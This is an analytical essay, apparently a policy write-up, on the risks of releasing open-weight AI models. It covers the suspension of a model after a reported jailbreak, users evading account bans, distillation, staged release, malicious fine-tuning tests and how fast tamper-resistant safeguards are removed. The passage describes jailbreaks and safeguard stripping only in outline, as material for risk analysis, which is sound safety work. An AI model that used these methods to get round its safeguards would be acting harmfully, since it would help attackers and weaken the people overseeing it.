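Economists showed in the 1970s why keeping a decision open can be valuable. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be to preserve it. Development cannot be undone, so if more information is coming, preserving the land has an extra value because it can still be developed later. They called this quasi-option value. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

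In an invented example, a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that its new model is harmless. If so, publishing the weights would bring 10 units more benefit over ten years than offering the model only through an API. If the model is dangerous, publishing would do 30 units of net harm. The expected value of publishing today is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so the developer would publish if it compared this only with never publishing.

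Now suppose that a year of API use would reveal whether the model is dangerous. Waiting loses a tenth of the benefit, but the developer can then publish only if the model is harmless, for an expected value of 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. If it waited and published regardless of what it learned, the expected value would be 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 27 = 1.8. The quasi-option value is the difference, 5.4 units, which the developer gains by acting on what it learns. This result does not depend on the developer being risk-averse, because the calculation compares only expected values.

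According to the OECD, waiting has value only if the consequences are uncertain, the commitment is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more. The developer also has to be willing to act on what it learns. In the example, waiting a year and then publishing regardless is worth 1.8, less than publishing at once.

How much the developer can expect to learn matters most when the model is probably safe. If the chance that it is harmless is 95%, publishing today is worth 8 units, and waiting a year is worth 8.55 if the year is certain to show whether the model is harmless. If that isn't certain, waiting is better only when the chance of finding out is at least 60%. This is one way to understand the objection in AI Frontiers that precaution based on speculative risks leaves everyone dependent on a few companies for models they can't inspect or adapt. Someone who thinks the danger is improbable,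 the losses from waiting large and the likely evidence poor can accept the argument about quasi-option value and still want to publish now.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn about the consequences over time whether or not the development went ahead. That is true of some facts about AI, such as how fast scaffolding improves on other models. But outsiders who have the weights can try things that API customers cannot, so some evidence may emerge only after the weights are published, when the developer can no longer withdraw that model. A developer can get some of this evidence earlier by attacking its own model or letting trusted testers do so.

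Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) adds that some of the conclusions change if the land can be partly developed. Access to an AI model also comes in degrees, so a developer can often learn from a limited release without committing to publish the weights.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched Fable 5 off for everyone. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, and access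 returned the next day.

The case shows how quickly a provider can withdraw a model once someone has made the decision. It is weaker evidence that a provider would choose to withdraw one, because the government forced this decision. Anthropic complied but disagreed, describing the problem as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. A jailbreak is a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards, and a universal one would unlock a range of harmful behaviour.

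The suspension may also have removed little risk. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, though US government testers at CAISI reportedly agreed that the safeguards were very strong.

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the formula, e would be lower than 99%, because e covers every way of misusing the model, while the filter's figure covers only one. The filter also blocked more harmless requests. IBTimes UK's *Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid* says a group called BridgeMind reported that the model's score on its debugging test fell from 86.2 to 25.9 after the relaunch. Nobody had independently verified the result, but complaints like this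 give a provider a reason not to tighten its safeguards.

Anthropic said that the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, which makes it hard to decide when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale with four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still requires, and how easily other people could find the technique. Anthropic promised to start countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. Such a commitment could raise q and shorten the delay if the company keeps it even when the model is earning a lot of money.

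### Account bans over biological research

Providers more often act against particular users than withdraw a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm.

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to genetically alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in research on how it spreads and evades the immune system. The application described the work as civilian, but a military institute would carry it out. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer its services. It banned the associated accounts and alerted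 governments and other AI companies.

The platform's operator returned within days and soon used new identities to open ordinary consumer accounts. The platform's users also kept reaching Claude through partner services with a "zero data retention" arrangement, which hid the content of their requests from Anthropic even though every request ran through its system. The operator then changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. The bans removed only part of the hazard, and some of that part moved to those other models.

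Restricting what the model would do seems to have worked better in another case. A researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher was left with two of the weakest. Anthropic estimated that these two models gave mostly clerical help.

CBS News noted that Anthropic could discover these cases partly because it oversees the system its models run on. If the same scientists had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would not have known there was anyone to ban.

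### When published weights are taken down

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted them a few hours later because they had forgotten the required toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces harmful or inappropriate content. By then, several people had downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The hosting company OctoAI had already added the model to its service and was still inviting customers to try it after Microsoft withdrew it, in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

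There is no sign that WizardLM-2 could help cause a catastrophe, and a missed toxicity test is a fairly minor problem. The case matters because Microsoft reacted about as quickly as anyone could expect and still failed to recall the model. In the formula, q was 1 and e was close to zero.

Reports from outside researchers also do less good when a model's weights are public. According to CBS News, the security company Mindgard jailbroke Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and got it to produce recipes for chemical weapons such as sarin. Mindgard told Moonshot but had received no reply at the time of the story. Moonshot could have fixed its own hosted service, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report, but not the copies that other people run.

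### What withdrawal cannot undo

Some harm will happen before the provider notices it. In another of Anthropic's cases, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. It took about an hour. Somebody planning a biological attack would still need months of laboratory work after that kind of help, which leaves time for the authorities to intervene. Cyberattacks can be much faster. Anthropic describes criminals who used AI to go from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The ability to withdraw a model is therefore worth less against a fast cyberattack, although it can still prevent the next one.

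Users also keep what the model gave them before they lost access. Anthropic banned a group in northern Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude. These were conventional weapons, though a banned user would also keep a laboratory protocol or working malware.

Commercial pressure may keep a provider from withdrawing a model at all. Withdrawing a popular model costs revenue, and customers who have built products on it may move to a competitor. The pressure probably grows the longer a model has been on sale, so a provider that would readily withdraw a three-day-old model might not withdraw one in its fourth year. Customers can also fairly object to a withdrawal. Everyone who relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight because of a problem few of them had anything to do with, and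 for some businesses that is a good reason to run open-weight models instead.

Other developers can train their own models on a closed model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic says it detected seven Chinese AI companies doing this without permission. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba shifted to another.

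Anthropic also accuses Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, of copying hacking skills shortly before it released GLM-5.3. Zhipu allegedly built hacking puzzles from public data about vulnerabilities and collected solutions from another American company's best model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried Fable 5 but gave up because of the safeguards. These are a competitor's accusations, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much GLM-5.3 gained. If they are true, some of a closed model's abilities are now in weights that anyone can download. The closed model's provider cannot withdraw those abilities, and its safeguards do not carry over.

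When a closed model's outputs make another model more dangerous, a budget that covers all developers should count the added hazard once, under the model that people actually use. A budget for the closed model alone would need an entry for the chance of this happening.

### Weight theft as a contingent charge

Stolen weights are an irreversible release that the developer did not choose. The developer can account for this risk by multiplying the probability of theft by the hazard it could no longer prevent by withdrawing the model. In the example, withdrawal midway through the fourth year prevents a cumulative hazard of 0.0375. If there is a 5% chance that someone steals the weights at launch and makes them public, the expected hazard rises by 0.05 × 0.0375, or about 0.0019, which raises the charge from 0.5% to about 0.7%.

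The 5% is invented. No theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, so there is no data for calculating a rate. Weights have leaked, however. OSAI Index, a catalogue of AI models, lists an earlier WizardLM model as based on Meta's LLaMA, whose weights were not openly available although a leaked version was "in wide circulation".

The calculation assumes that stolen weights spread as widely as published ones. A government that stole a model and kept it secret would give far fewer people access, though it might be a more capable attacker than anyone who would have used widely shared weights. In this example, a theft in the first year causes the same loss as one in the third, because the loss is the hazard that the provider could have prevented by withdrawing the model in the fourth. Theft after withdrawal still does damage, so a provider that stops selling a dangerous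 model has to either delete the weights or keep guarding them.

Small weaknesses in the withdrawal option add up. Suppose the provider has an 80% chance of acting, acting removes 90% of the later hazard, and the weights have a 5% chance of already being public. The option then prevents 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 68%, of the hazard after the middle of year four. The charge is 1.7%, more than three times the 0.5% for a provider that does everything right, but still well under half of the open-weight charge.

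### API first, weights later

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can offer the model through an API first, so that it can still withdraw the model until then. This is called staged release. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, did this with GLM-5.3 and gave safety as the reason.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks for further tests and stronger safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that Z.ai attributes the improvement to later training.

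SemiAnalysis noted that customers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's API and coding products during the delay. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that only vetted security partners could use the sensitive exploit features. Z.ai then published the weights, and anyone can now download them from Hugging Face. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, said this was the first time, to his knowledge, that a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights. Concordia AI later wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Z.ai, so Wagner may not be neutral.

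A two-week delay by itself barely changes the lifetime charge. At 0.1% a year, the hazard over two weeks is about 0.004%, compared with 4.2% over ten years on the rising path. The delay is valuable mainly if the developer might find something during it that would stop publication. A 5% chance of that lowers the expected charge by about 0.2 percentage points. If the developer would publish whatever it found, this part of the value is zero. Z.ai announced at the start that the weights would be available in two weeks, which suggests that it expected to find problems it could fix, not a reason to keep the model closed.

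The delay can also help defenders, even if publication is certain. According to eWeek, Z.ai listed 2,436 vulnerabilities that it had found in 269 open-source projects. Axios reports that it also offered to scan other projects for their maintainers. Attackers can't use the weights to exploit flaws that are repaired before the release, though two weeks is a short time to make those repairs.

Staged release works best against dangers that appear early, such as a serious jailbreak or an ability that the developer's tests missed. It helps much less when the hazard grows slowly. In the ten-year example, the hazard does not pass 0.2% a year until the fourth year, so an API stage of two weeks, or even two years, would end before then. API customers also can't remove the model's refusals or retrain it freely, so their use reveals little about what attackers could do with the weights. To learn that,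 the developer has to let its testers modify the model during the API stage. It also has to decide beforehand which results would make it keep the weights closed.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register before using the most capable models for security exploits. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Its framework with Concordia AI says that if a developer later finds a published model unacceptably dangerous, only "ecosystem-level responses" remain. These responses, such as checks on users by the sites that distribute the model, depend on other people's cooperation.

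## Estimating the charge before release

The developer of an open-weight model can do little after publication, so it has to estimate the risk correctly beforehand. It starts with the most an attacker could do with the model today. It then converts this capability into a hazard rate, forecasts how the rate will change, allows for its own uncertainty, and decides how much to lower the estimate to account for safeguards.

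### The most an attacker could do today

A developer that tests only the version it plans to publish learns mainly how well the model refuses harmful requests, but an attacker would modify the model first. Before OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues therefore ran a malicious fine-tuning test, in which a developer trains its own model for harmful tasks to see what an attacker could obtain.

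Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers), the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure US dollar budget for computing. Such an attacker could do a lot of extra training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own best training methods. They covered biology and cyberattacks but left out AI self-improvement because they thought the model was not close to high capability in that area.

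Extra training that rewarded compliance brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without lowering the model's general ability. The team then trained one version on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles. The table compares the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
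|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | Similar on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1; the other two not tested |
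| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not tested |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not tested |

OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level in its safety policy for models that can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss added little to what was already available, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

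The long-answer test on biological threats shows why the modified version matters. The version OpenAI published scored zero because it refused every question. After fine-tuning, the same model exceeded the human expert score of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, despite extra training aimed at that weakness.

Training for cyberattacks achieved much less. The score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no other method the team tried added more than four percentage points. Most failures came from managing time badly, struggling with tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with hacking. By extrapolation, the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. Wallace and colleagues thought a well-resourced attacker might manage that when searching public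 code for flaws, but that so many attempts would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

They also listed reasons why the results might be too low. Their training data were limited and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolding was simple, and they did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and some scores were uncertain by several points. They did not try to settle how risky the release was.

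The study's main limit as a basis for a lifetime charge is that it measured what a skilled team at OpenAI could extract from the weights in 2025. That may exceed what any real attacker could have done that year, since few had comparable training methods. But someone who downloads the same file in 2029 will have newer scaffolding, stronger models to learn from and cheaper hardware. Better scaffolding can also fix weaknesses such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools. The result is therefore a reasonable basis for estimating the hazard in the first year, but of little use for estimating it in the tenth.

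Few developers have even this much evidence. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes testing a model's worst-case capabilities after adversarial fine-tuning as a crucial step for open-weight releases.

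Skipping the test causes larger errors for larger models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared models with their safeguards intact to the same models without them. Each version's score was the share of dangerous requests it answered multiplied by its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores.

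The original models in Meta's Llama 3 family, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, typically answered fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology. Versions with their safeguards removed answered up to 95%. Accuracy rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The combined score is the share of requests answered multiplied by accuracy. If the smallest and largest models both answered 95% of requests without safeguards, they would score about 0.52 and 0.81. With safeguards intact, nearly every model scored below 0.05.

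A developer that tested only intact models would therefore see almost no difference in risk between a model small enough to run on a phone and one that needs a data centre. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. However, they tested only these two families, and neither had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

### From a test score to a hazard

A score of 0.81 does not mean that four out of five attacks would succeed. Each multiple-choice question has four possible answers, so a model that answered every question at random would score about 0.25. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the test's biology questions right. The smallest Llama model's 55% is only nine points higher.

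Harder tests still don't measure how much a model would help a real attacker. Fine-tuned gpt-oss did better than experts at written answers about biological threats but worse at finding errors in protocols. Which result matters more depends on where an attacker would get stuck, and the scores don't show that. Trials in which people attempt a laboratory task with or without a model come closer to measuring the help an attacker would get, though the participants will differ from attackers in skill and persistence.

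The hazard has four factors: N, a, Δp and s. A test score is evidence mainly about Δp, the amount by which the model raises an attempt's chance of success. Estimates of the other three have to come from a threat model, which describes who might attack and how, and from people who know the field.

Zhang proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. He wants developers to fix these assumptions before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before running a trial. Fixing them early would also help with accounting, because a developer could otherwise look at the results and then choose an attacker who happened to fail.

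The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* organises the estimate slightly differently, around the environment in which people use the model, the source of the threat, the capability the model provides and society's resilience. The threat source corresponds to N and a, and the capability to Δp. Resilience affects both Δp and s, since good defences can stop an attack or limit its damage. The framework recommends stricter capability limits for open weights because the same capability is more likely to lead to unchecked misuse when the weights are open. A lifetime charge already includes that difference if the developer tests without removable safeguards and assumes it can't withdraw the model, so an extra margin for openness would count that difference twice.

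Suppose, with invented numbers, that a panel of experts considers people with some laboratory training and access to a modified model. The panel estimates that there are 200,000 of them and that one in 100,000 attempts an attack each year, which makes two attempts a year. It thinks the model raises the chance of success from 0.10% to 0.35%, and that one success in five would become a catastrophe. The hazard is then:

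2 × 0.0025 × 0.2 = 0.001, or 0.1% a year

N may be large even though very few groups could afford a seven-figure training run. According to the framework, once somebody has made a harmful version, they can pass it on to large numbers of people. A single well-funded group, or an enthusiast whose employer is willing to pay, could therefore fund the training for everyone else.

Suppose the expensive version raises the chance of success by 0.25 percentage points, as in the example, and a version with only its refusals removed raises it by 0.05 points. If nobody shares the expensive version, the 200,000 people add a hazard of 0.02% a year. If somebody shares it on the first day, that hazard is 0.1% a year. A developer that thinks the two outcomes equally likely should use the average, 0.06%, plus any hazard from the well-funded group itself. Running a very large model also costs money, so N should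 include only people who could pay for that.

Experts will disagree about each of these numbers. If each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, they will partly cancel, and the product could be wrong by a factor of about nine in either direction. The 0.1% estimate would then have a range of about 0.01% to 0.9%, which is proportionally about as wide as Righetti's range of 0.15% to 13% for AI-assisted epidemics. A panel should therefore record a range and its reasons for each factor, so that anyone with later evidence about one factor can correct the estimate without redoing the rest.

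### Checking growth forecasts on old models

A growth forecast also needs to treat N and Δp separately, because different evidence bears on each. Hardware prices and the spread of installers give some evidence about N. For Δp, the developer has to guess how much more people will learn to get out of the same weights.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities applies only to one testing configuration unless it specifies how the testers elicited them. It cites Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which observed that models often fail a task without tools or scaffolding but succeed with better elicitation. The release-day score of gpt-oss therefore reflects both the weights and the testing methods of August 2025.

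Retests of old weights, which could reveal a ceiling on their abilities, would also let researchers check growth forecasts by comparing the new results with those from release day. gpt-oss is a good candidate because OpenAI has already made a serious attempt to find its worst-case capabilities. If a model's developer made only a weak attempt, some of the apparent growth would be capabilities that a better tester could have found on release day.

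The retest should use the same tasks and assume an attacker with a similar budget. Forecasters should first see only the release-day results and write down what they expect, because the purpose is to find out whether such forecasts are any good. If a measure of success rises from S₁ to S₂ over t years, the yearly growth rate is:

g = (S₂ / S₁)^(1/t) − 1

If an attacker's success rate rose from 10% to 17% in two years, it grew by 30% a year. Small measurement errors change this estimate a lot. If both measurements could be off by three percentage points, the true rates might have been 13% and 14%, for growth of 4% a year, or 7% and 20%, for growth of 69% a year. A useful estimate would require testing several old models on many tasks.

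The tasks must not be too hard either. gpt-oss solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints, and a growth rate cannot be calculated from a starting score of zero. Tasks that give credit for partial progress would help. Even then, the growth rate of a score is only a stand-in for the growth rate of Δp, so the panel that converted the first score into a hazard should also convert the second score.

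As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a retest of this kind for an older open-weight model's dangerous capabilities. Wei and colleagues came close when they measured how far an open-weight coding model improved with eight GPU-hours of work, but they compared different amounts of effort at a single point in time, so their result can't be used to estimate a yearly rate. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that simple modifications can significantly raise a model's capabilities above those its developer advertised, and that researchers do not understand this effect well in open-weight models.

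It is surprising that no one has run a retest, since it would be cheap. The old weights and many of the tests are still available, and running them would not require the developer's permission. Even a finding of no growth would be useful, because it would be the best argument for a low charge.

### Why uncertainty raises the charge

Without such evidence, a developer cannot justify using a single growth rate. The next table shows the ten-year total at different growth rates if the hazard starts at 0.1% a year.

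| Growth a year | Hazard in year 10 | H over ten years | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.010 | 1.0% |
| 15% | 0.35% | 0.020 | 2.0% |
| 30% | 1.06% | 0.043 | 4.2% |
| 45% | 2.8% | 0.089 | 8.5% |
| 60% | 6.9% | 0.182 | 16.6% |

If growth is equally likely to be 0% or 60%, the average is still 30%, but the expected probability is (1.0% + 16.6%) / 2, or about 8.8%, compared with 4.2% if growth is certain to be 30%. Uncertainty about growth therefore more than doubles the charge.

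This happens because growth compounds. Raising the rate from 30% to 60% adds 12.4 percentage points, while lowering it to 0% removes only 3.2, so the two errors do not cancel out. A narrower range has a smaller effect. If growth is equally likely to be 15% or 45%, the expected probability is 5.3%.

A lifetime charge is an expected cumulative hazard, so for the wide range a developer would enter the average of 0.010 and 0.182, which is 0.096. If it instead calculated the charge from its average growth rate, it would enter 0.043.

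The result depends heavily on whether the hazard can keep growing. At 60% a year, it reaches 69 times its starting value by the tenth year. If the hazard stopped growing at ten times its starting value, the expected probability would be 3.7% with uncertain growth, slightly less than the 4.1% with growth known to be 30% a year. If it stopped at twenty times, uncertainty would raise the charge from 4.2% to 5.4%. A developer that wants to ignore its uncertainty about growth therefore needs a reason to expect a fairly low ceiling, such as evidence that old models' scores stopped rising.

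Uncertainty about the starting hazard also raises the average hazard. If the 0.1% could be wrong by a factor of nine in either direction, the high values raise the average far more than the low ones reduce it. For a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 90% of the probability inside that range, the average is about 2.4 times the middle estimate, or 0.24% a year. If growth is known to be 30% a year, the ten-year cumulative hazard then rises from 0.043 to 0.10. Experts usually find it more natural to give their middle estimate, so someone has to convert it into an average before using it in the calculation.

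Uncertainty raises the charge because the unfavourable cases are much worse than the middle ones, and a budget that used only middle estimates would tend to run out early. A developer may object that this punishes it for admitting ignorance, and in a sense it does. A developer could also shrink its charge by claiming more confidence than it has, which is a good reason to let outsiders set the range.

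A developer also cannot count on errors cancelling out across many releases. If new scaffolding makes one old model's hazard grow at 60% a year, it will probably do the same for others. Ten releases would together add a probability of 10% if all their hazards stayed constant, but 84% if all of them grew at 60% a year.

Better information would let the developer publish the model with a 1.0% charge and keep the one with a 16.6% charge behind an API. It would not lower the average charge, because half of the time the developer would learn that growth was 60%.

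### Safeguards that survive modification

Only protections that are built into the weights and hard to remove should lower the charge. External filters and refusal training don't qualify, because users of an open-weight model can quickly remove both.

The main candidate is keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of them, they first removed documents that might teach the model about biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents. A more selective version used a second program to check the documents a keyword list had flagged, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

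The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge, but they scored no better than chance on the version of the biology test that is hardest to pass by guessing. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps (each step adjusts the weights once, after a small batch of examples) and about 300 million tokens of related text. This was more than ten times the resistance of the safeguards used for comparison, which developers add after initial training.

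This is a smaller obstacle than the number of steps suggests. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, or 34 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, a million dollars would buy nearly 10,000 times as much. The attacker in O'Brien and colleagues' test therefore had far less money than the one in OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, and a developer shouldn't combine a capability estimate for one with a durability estimate for the other. Money may not be the attacker's main problem, though. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is unclear whether difficulty obtaining suitable training data would hold attackers back.

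Filtering also leaves a gap, because the filtered models could still answer dangerous questions when given the relevant text, as a search tool might do. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, prevented this unless the attacker also fine-tuned the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the model adds little in such cases, because the attacker could have searched for the text directly. The counterargument is that experts search better than novices, so a model that knows the subject may also search better than one that doesn't. Nobody seems to have tested this directly in large models.

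Filtering in commercial models has had less effect. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related sources in gpt-oss's training data and reused earlier filters for hazardous material. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction, and found no sign that the reduction had lowered gpt-oss's biology scores. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which lowered the model's hacking score only modestly. A developer should therefore get credit for filtering only to the extent that it measurably reduces the model's capability.

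*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. Filtering may be especially hard to apply to cyberattacks, because attacking software takes much the same knowledge as protecting it.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) reported that an inexpensive attack could erase or even reverse the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models' advantage, although it limits this conclusion to its own runs and computing budget. The original claim had stood for about 14 months. The paper is the closest thing to a retest of old weights with newer methods, but it tested a safeguard's durability, not how much the model's dangerous capabilities had grown.

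Safeguards that developers add later in training have done worse. Unlearning methods are meant to remove knowledge the model already has, while other methods train the model to resist tampering. The table compares what it took to undo each kind of safeguard.

| Safeguard | How much modification it survived | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Undone with 51 examples | Dombrowski and colleagues |
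| Unlearning | Undone with fewer than 100 examples | Studies cited in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* |
| Tamper-resistant training, including unlearning designed to resist tampering | Several hundred steps at most | Outside tests cited in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* |
| Filtering of training data | 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, later disputed | O'Brien and colleagues, who built the models |

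*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats both the tenfold advantage of filtering and the limit of several hundred steps for unlearning. The ranking seems sound, but the rows are not strictly comparable because a step may use one example or many. *TamperBench* (2026), a proposed standard set of tests, criticizes studies of tamper resistance for using different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success.

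Results also depend on who ran the test. Creators of tamper-resistant training methods have often reported that their models withstood thousands or tens of thousands of examples, and outsiders then broke the safeguards within a few hundred steps. The figure for filtering comes from the people who built the filter, so outside testing may lower it too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the robustness of safeguards is still hard to evaluate reliably, which leaves their effect on real attackers uncertain.

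Some safeguards fail even when nobody attacks them. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary encyclopedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats did not change. It is hard to justify ten years of credit for a safeguard that fails when a company adapts the model to its own documents.

### How long the credit should last

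Suppose a safeguard removes 80% of the hazard until it fails, and the hazard then returns to the path with 30% yearly growth. The table shows the ten-year charge for different safeguard lifetimes.

| How long the safeguard holds | Ten-year probability |
|---|---|
| No time at all | 4.2% |
| 1 year | 4.1% |
| 2 years | 4.0% |
| 5 years | 3.5% |
| 10 years | 0.85% |

A safeguard that holds for two years barely lowers the charge, because most of the hazard on this path comes later. If the hazard halves every two years, the same safeguard reduces the charge from 0.33% to 0.19%. Short-lived safeguards are therefore most valuable for dangers that fade quickly, such as attacks on software flaws that defenders will soon fix. But the most durable safeguard so far works better for biology, where the danger may last much longer.

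One option is to credit a safeguard with the number of years that outsiders have tried and failed to break it on an earlier model of similar size. Two years of failed attempts would justify two years of credit, provided the attempts used a realistic budget and the best methods available. A new safeguard would start with no credit, whatever the developer's own tests showed, because the record of tamper-resistant training suggests that such tests are a poor guide.

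A developer can gather evidence about a safeguard in advance. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, including the filtered ones, which allowed outsiders to attack them. The models were too weak to be dangerous. A company could likewise release a small model with the safeguard it plans to use on a larger one, and pay people who break it.

The developer must also avoid counting a safeguard twice. If it ran its malicious fine-tuning test on a model with filtered training data, the measured capability and the hazard calculated from it already reflect the filter. A further deduction would be justified only if the test had supplied the attacker with the missing knowledge. In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues did not restore the filtered documents, and they acknowledged that an attacker who did so might get more capability from the model. For that release, the filter could justify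 raising the hazard estimate to allow for someone eventually restoring the documents.

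## Ways to book the charge against a budget

An estimate of lifetime risk will change as people learn more, so a budget needs rules for when the developer records the risk and what happens when the estimate changes. The developer could record each year's risk as it arises, or the whole lifetime's risk at release. It could also record the lifetime's risk and revalue it every year, or add a reserve in case the estimate is too low.

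The ledgers below use invented numbers for illustration. They show cumulative hazard as a percentage, so the rising path's H of 0.0426 appears as 4.26%.

### Charging each year's risk as it arises

Suppose a developer may add at most 1% of hazard a year and publishes one open-weight model every year. Each model's hazard follows the rising path, starting at 0.1% a year and growing by 30% a year. No model supersedes another, so the hazards add up.

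The crudest version of this rule counts only the first-year risk of each new model. The table compares the risk the developer books with the actual hazard from everything it has published. The last column shows that hazard if the developer stops publishing after the fifth model.

| Year | Booked for the new model | Actual hazard | Actual hazard if releases stop after year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
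| 2 | 0.1% | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.62% | 0.62% |
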